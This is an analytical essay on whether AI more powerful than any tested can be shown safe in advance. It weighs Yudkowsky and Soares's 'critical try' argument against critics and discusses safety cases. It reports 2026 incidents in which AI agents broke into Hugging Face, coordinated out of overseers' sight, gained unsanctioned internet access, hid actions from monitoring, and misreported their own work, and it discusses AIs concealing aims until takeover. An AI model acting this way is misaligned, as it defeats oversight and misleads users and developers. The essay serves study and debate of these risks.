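Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people should accept the experts' estimate of one in a billion unchanged, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The combined estimate is then about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the experts' figure.

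They recommend having other people repeat the calculations, deriving the risk from different theories, and assigning a "red team" to argue that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. They say such methods could, in many cases, make errors several orders of magnitude rarer, but they offer no measurements to support this. Knight and Leveson's student programmers made many of the same mistakes even though they worked separately, which is a reason to expect a smaller improvement.

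### Arguments that predict disaster

The formula also applies to arguments for the opposite conclusion. Another Castle bomb, tested five weeks after Bravo, yielded 0.11 megatons when its designers had expected one megaton. Suppose an argument implies that a disaster is 99.9% certain, but the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and without it we would put the chance of disaster at 10%. The chance of disaster is then 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 82%.

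The correction multiplies the chance of escape by about 180, but the danger is still great enough to require action. A small chance that the argument is wrong can raise a very low estimate of risk a thousandfold, but only a very large chance of error would make a near-certain disaster improbable.

Large doubts may be justified when an argument is long, as some arguments for catastrophe from AI are. If ten steps must all be right, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the argument has only about a 35% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, the disaster may still happen for some other reason, so the estimated chance of disaster depends heavily on how dangerous the technology would seem to someone who had never heard the argument.

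## Whether AI more powerful than any tested can be shown safe in advance

The best-known argument that AI will cause a catastrophe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can't make superintelligence safe with anything like current methods. They define *superintelligence* as AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Their argument concerns both how training affects an AI's motives and how much anyone can learn from tests on weaker systems.

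### The gap between testable AI and dangerous AI

*Alignment* means, roughly, getting an AI to do what people intend. For superintelligence, *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the book's website, defines it as the challenge of getting useful work from the system reliably and without a catastrophe. The part of the argument about testing goes like this:

1. Developers can safely test alignment only on AI that is too weak to take over, because a failed test on a stronger system could kill everyone.
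2. Alignment has to hold in AI that is strong enough to take over.
3. If it fails there, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
4. So whatever developers learn from weak AI has to carry over to strong AI at the first critical try.

Pioneers who died in failed experiments usually left colleagues who could carry on. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a failed superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving no one to try again.

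Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap by supposing that you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But in the town he can't order the army to intimidate parliament, and the townspeople can still throw him out.

An AI that wants to help people and an AI that would take over if it could will both behave well while they are weak, provided the second understands that an attempt would fail. Good behaviour by a weak AI is therefore poor evidence of which kind it is. This problem resembles evaluation awareness, but making the test more realistic doesn't solve it, because a model that can't distinguish a test from real use may still know that it is too weak to take over.

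Researchers could try to read a model's intentions from its internal activity, or test it by convincing it that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable. Nobody could fully test that theory before relying on it.

These four premises don't establish how likely failure is. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares need a fifth premise, that what works on weak AI will probably not work on strong AI. They think it almost certainly won't, because training produces preferences that nobody can predict. A review in Lawfare calls their thesis unproven and says they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

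### Why Yudkowsky thinks gradual progress isn't enough

In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a post about projects that allow only one try. He complains that critics keep mistaking his claim for others, such as that superintelligence would win instantly or that people can learn nothing from weaker AI, and he says his argument doesn't depend on either.

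One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. Its designers had made it possible to change the software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. That error kept the lander from receiving a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

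He also discusses Mars Observer, whose builders understood the relevant physics and chemistry far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model.

His third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building along its borders in 1929. The French army left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because it calculated that German troops would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would have given it time to bring up reinforcements. In May 1940 German troops got through faster than expected, and France fell. France could survive losing a soldier or a battle and learn from it, but it had no chance to rebuild the line after losing the war.

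Many critics expect AI to improve gradually, so that developers can learn as they go. Yudkowsky answers that the invasion of France was gradual too, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but the French could not redesign their defences in between. Even if progress is smooth, at some point AI that could not take over is followed by AI that could, and developers still have to generalise from the first to the second.

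He is right about that, but gradual progress can make the last step smaller. A method that has worked on an AI almost able to take over is better evidence than one that has worked only on a chatbot. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience helps, but he thinks the remaining difference will be much larger than the one between NASA's test chambers and space, which was enough to cause Mars Observer's failure. One reply to his post says that the disagreement must therefore be about how much of that experience carries over, and that his arguments can't determine the amount.

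The three disasters can't show how often such projects fail, since he chose them because they were disasters. He grants that most space probes succeed. He thinks this is because good engineers attempt only what established science strongly implies should work, and he says nobody has a comparable theory of AI. This contrast between probes and AI supports his conclusion better than the disasters do.

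### When a critical try would happen, and how to avoid one

According to a 2024 analysis, having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Acting on an assumption is a critical try whenever being wrong would be disastrous. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and could not learn from being wrong. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely.

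People get some complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by working beforehand in low-stakes conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. The dispute is about whether such conditions exist for AI. They might not if AI systems work against the tests.

The same analysis addresses when the first critical try would occur. It uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying, and distinguishes four kinds.

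| Kind of advantage | What it means | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if many AIs sought power within a short time, even without coordinating | Hardest, because preventing communication is not enough |
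| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer time | Easier than over a short time, because people could notice and correct each case |

Defending against one kind of AI advantage can create another. To stop an AI hacker that is better than any human, a government might need an equally good AI to defend its computers. The two AIs might then be able to take over together, even though neither could alone. The government could try to prevent them from communicating, or rely more on defences that don't involve AI agents. But even AIs that never communicate might seek power at the same time if a war weakened everyone, or if they saw another AI try.

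If no AI or group of AIs ever gains such an advantage, premise 2 never applies. This would be like giving the parachutist a reserve parachute. But AIs meant to restrain one another may share faults, as the students' separately written programs did, especially if companies train them in similar ways.

Yudkowsky expects several superintelligences to reach an agreement that leaves people out. He adds that any plan to balance them against one another would also get only one try. That is true, but a plan with one try can still lower the risk.

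### Learning from systems in between

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharp boundary where there is a long continuum, from powerless agents to agents that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity.

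Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a middle range, where it can resist control in some circumstances but not others. People could then observe problems and correct them, as they did with cars and aircraft. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and attribute this to OpenAI releasing models, observing problems and fixing them, without any single solution to alignment.

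This is good evidence that developers can fix problems they can see and survive, but weaker evidence about an AI that hides a problem until correction is impossible. S.K., a forum user who answered the essay point by point, notes that no existing model could take over or live independently of people. A current model would gain nothing by trying, so the absence of attempts is little evidence of what a stronger model would do.

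Some alignment researchers reply that such an AI would have to hide its aims almost perfectly. Models still make mistakes at most tasks, so they should make mistakes at concealment too. They could also do a lot of visible harm long before they could take over the world. Suppose each generation of models has hostile aims and a 30% chance of revealing them. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten generations reveals its aims is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

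But the chances may not be independent. If whatever hides the aims in one generation also hides them in the next, ten generations that show no hostile aims might give little more evidence of safety than one. The researchers' corrections could also make models better at concealment. If researchers find a model that plots openly and train it until the plotting stops, they may have removed its hostile aims or only the open plotting.

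The reply is still serious because it requires Yudkowsky and Soares to explain how an AI too careless to hide anything would become careful enough to hide everything without people noticing much in between. They can answer that people may notice and carry on anyway. In that case, the disaster would follow many ignored warnings, and better decisions could prevent it.

### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

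Barnett and colleagues also object that the theory makes no testable predictions about existing models. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never trained it for, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

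People trust a colleague's cookies because countless colleagues have brought food to work, many of them could have poisoned it, and almost none of it was poisoned. The comparison leaves out this track record, which has no equivalent for AI because no AI has yet had the opportunity to take over the world and chosen not to.

Yudkowsky and Soares cited six kinds of misbehaviour in existing models, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and rare. S.K. doubts that human drives would be reassuring, since humans have committed genocide. Because both sides can fit the same list into their theories, it is not strong evidence for either.

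Another reply compares the theory to a warning that a growing fire will kill a dog. If the fire keeps growing, that counts against people who said it would die down, but not against people who expected it to grow and somehow spare the dog. No observation before the end can decide between this second group and the people who gave the warning, so if one side's prediction is unfalsifiable, so is the other's. The same was true of the two rival theories about the parachute design.

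If a theory would fit whatever present models did, their behaviour can't support it, which limits how confident anyone should be in it. Its defenders have to rely on reasoning about causes. Such reasoning can be sound, as it was for the engineers who worried about Challenger's seals in the cold. The causal argument about AI is that a system with goals of its own has a reason to wait until it can win before acting on them.

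Researchers can study whether training produces such goals in existing models, but they can't use those models to observe what happens after a takeover becomes possible. Calling the whole theory unfalsifiable conflates these two questions.

### Ten generations that each align the next

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a way to get from tested AI to more powerful AI without people ever having to align something vastly smarter than themselves. Its author thinks an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the view that it is more than 98% likely.

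The proposal starts with AI agents that can do research tasks a human expert would need 12 months to complete. Developers train them to follow instructions on tasks whose results people can still check. The developers then ask the agents to build a successor that can be trusted with 24-month tasks. That successor builds a more capable one, and so on. At each stage, a system only has to align a slightly stronger successor.

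The weaker system has to judge the stronger one's work, which is difficult. The post suggests two solutions. Many 12-month agents could work together to assess one 24-month agent. Or they could give it problems whose answers they know and have hidden from it, such as forecasting questions about past events.

Each step can fail. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

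| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

As with the parts of a machine, dependence between failures could change the chain's 60% chance of success to anything from 50% to 95%. If each generation could detect and repair half the failures in its successor, the chance of failure per step would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the chain's chance of success would rise to about 78%.

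Dividing a dangerous change into smaller steps makes it safer only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. Suppose developers replace 10 steps, each with a 5% risk of failure, with 20 steps of half the size. If halving the size of a step also halves its risk, the chance that every step succeeds stays at about 60% (0.975²⁰). If it cuts the risk to a quarter, the chance rises to about 78%.

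The post gives a reason to think it might. As AI systems do more work that people can't evaluate, they can also do more to check each other. Critics reply that this helps only if the checkers are already trustworthy. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand only appeared to hold a ball, and human judges rewarded it because they couldn't tell the difference. An AI could similarly learn to produce safety arguments that only look sound.

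Yudkowsky and Soares object to the first link in the chain because they think an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to be more capable than human geniuses, and would therefore be too dangerous to trust. The post's author thinks a system that reliably does year-long research tasks would be enough. The author accepts that some early systems might be able to take over, but argues that to do so they would have to disobey instructions on tasks much like those they trained on.

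If that is right, the first critical try would come early, in fairly familiar conditions. That would be better than handing power to a superintelligence all at once, but there would still be a critical try, and its outcome would depend on whether research tasks with an opportunity to take over resemble those without one.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

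People who expect to learn from intermediate systems can point out that the agents misbehaved while they were weak enough to be stopped, instead of waiting for a better opportunity. Nobody died, and OpenAI changed its procedures. The agents' apparent aim was also closely tied to the test, with no sign of a long-term plan against humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters can point out that OpenAI had not contained its agents or kept them from coordinating. Unsanctioned communication between agents is a problem if people have to rely on AIs to restrain one another. A developer can also correct only the failures it knows about. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and disclosed it four days before OpenAI concluded, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible.

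In August OpenAI paused some *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and early evidence that the Astra model might have reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones provided "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The precaution was reasonable, but it relied on the disputed inference from smaller systems to a larger one.

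The UK's AI Security Institute also found agents exceeding their instructions. A headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI* refers to 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks. These unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, 40 runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. The result supports the view that tests can catch misbehaviour in current agents, but it provides little evidence about agents that would misbehave only when they expected to succeed.

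In September, an internal OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. It now trains them without live internet access and says this is partly because of limits in alignment research and monitoring, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

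In both cases, people found and corrected mistakes in time. But because of the monitoring flaw, a record that looked clean could have been missing hundreds of actions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

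OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. On that view, the tests worked because they let the developers find a bad model, keep it from the public and learn from it, much as the Webb team learned from a release device that failed on the ground.

The episode also shows that a newer model can be less well aligned than the one before it. This complicates Barnett and colleagues' account of steady improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as well as any plan that relies on each generation being trustworthy enough to build the next. Such a plan can still work after a badly aligned generation if someone catches the problem, but they have to catch it every time.

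OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for further training. If a retrained model passed the tests, the strength of that evidence would depend on what the retraining had changed. Suppose half of all candidate models are misaligned, and the tests catch 80% of those and never fail an aligned one. A candidate that passes then has a 5 in 6 chance of being aligned. If retraining instead taught misaligned models to avoid the behaviour the tests detect, so that the tests caught only 40% of them, the chance would be 5 in 8. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had greater evaluation awareness, so this concern is not only theoretical.

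### Safety cases before training continues

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It thought a safety case should ideally give an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

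On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This nearly concedes Yudkowsky's point that the tests differ from the real conditions, although OpenAI disagrees with him about what to do.

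The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring during training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks;
- track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which training stops;
- attack their own security with partly trained versions of the same model;
- keep records of agents' actions that the agents can't alter;
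- pause a run automatically after a serious alert.

They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. Otherwise training might reward reasoning that looks innocent, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one could veto the run.

Having partly trained models attack the company's own security is a sensible way to take small steps. If the current version can't break out, a version with slightly more training may not be able to either. The company has to repeat the test often enough that no new ability appears between checks. The test also assumes that the model tries as hard as it can, and a model with reasons to hide its abilities might not.

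Containment and monitoring are useful because they may still work when alignment fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, recommends isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections after release. But a sufficiently capable model could defeat several of these layers at once, which would be a common-cause failure.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and they leave the decision with the company that wants to train the model. A veto protects the public only if somebody is willing to use it when doing so would seriously harm their employer. The summer's pauses and the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra are some evidence that OpenAI will accept such harm, but it did so after failures that everyone could see.

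A newer proposal would limit capability itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards for how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence grew. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became too capable for people to understand.

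In effect, they propose to postpone the critical try until the evidence is better. This depends on measuring how close the critical try is. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. But like loss, perplexity doesn't reliably indicate what a model can do. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

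### Observations that would favour either side

The events of 2026 fit both views because neither side had said in advance what it expected. Results that one side considers more likely than the other does would be more useful evidence.

| Subject of study | Result that would favour learning in stages | Result that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the next model | Rates of misbehaviour match forecasts made before training | Fixes that worked on one model repeatedly fail on the next |
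| Models with deliberately planted hidden goals | Auditors find the goals as often in stronger models as in weaker ones | Auditors find them less often as models get stronger |
| Models given more power | Behaviour stays the same when a harmful option becomes practical | A good record ends when a harmful option becomes practical |
| Models' reasoning and internal activity | Reliable methods find no sign of waiting for an opportunity | A model holds back because it expects to be caught |

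Suppose an assessor thinks auditors would still find planted goals in a stronger model with probability 80% if learning in stages works, and 30% if it doesn't. One such finding multiplies the odds that it works by about 2.7, and three independent findings multiply them by about 19. But planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, so the assessor might reasonably give these results less weight.

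One sceptic asks developers for a simpler demonstration that they have alignment under control, which is to reduce lying, destructive mistakes and improper refusals almost to zero on tasks that current models can already do. Developers have not done this, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty. Another sceptic warns that a measured rate of zero might only mean that developers had removed the failures their tests could detect. To answer this objection, developers would need new tests designed by people who had no part in the training.

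A test with real but limited power would be more informative than another simulation. Developers could let a model control something valuable that they could survive losing, such as a budget or a set of computers. If models kept behaving well as the stakes grew, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about the gap would become less plausible. Developers would still have to rely on the results of these smaller increases when judging the last one, to power that nobody could take back.
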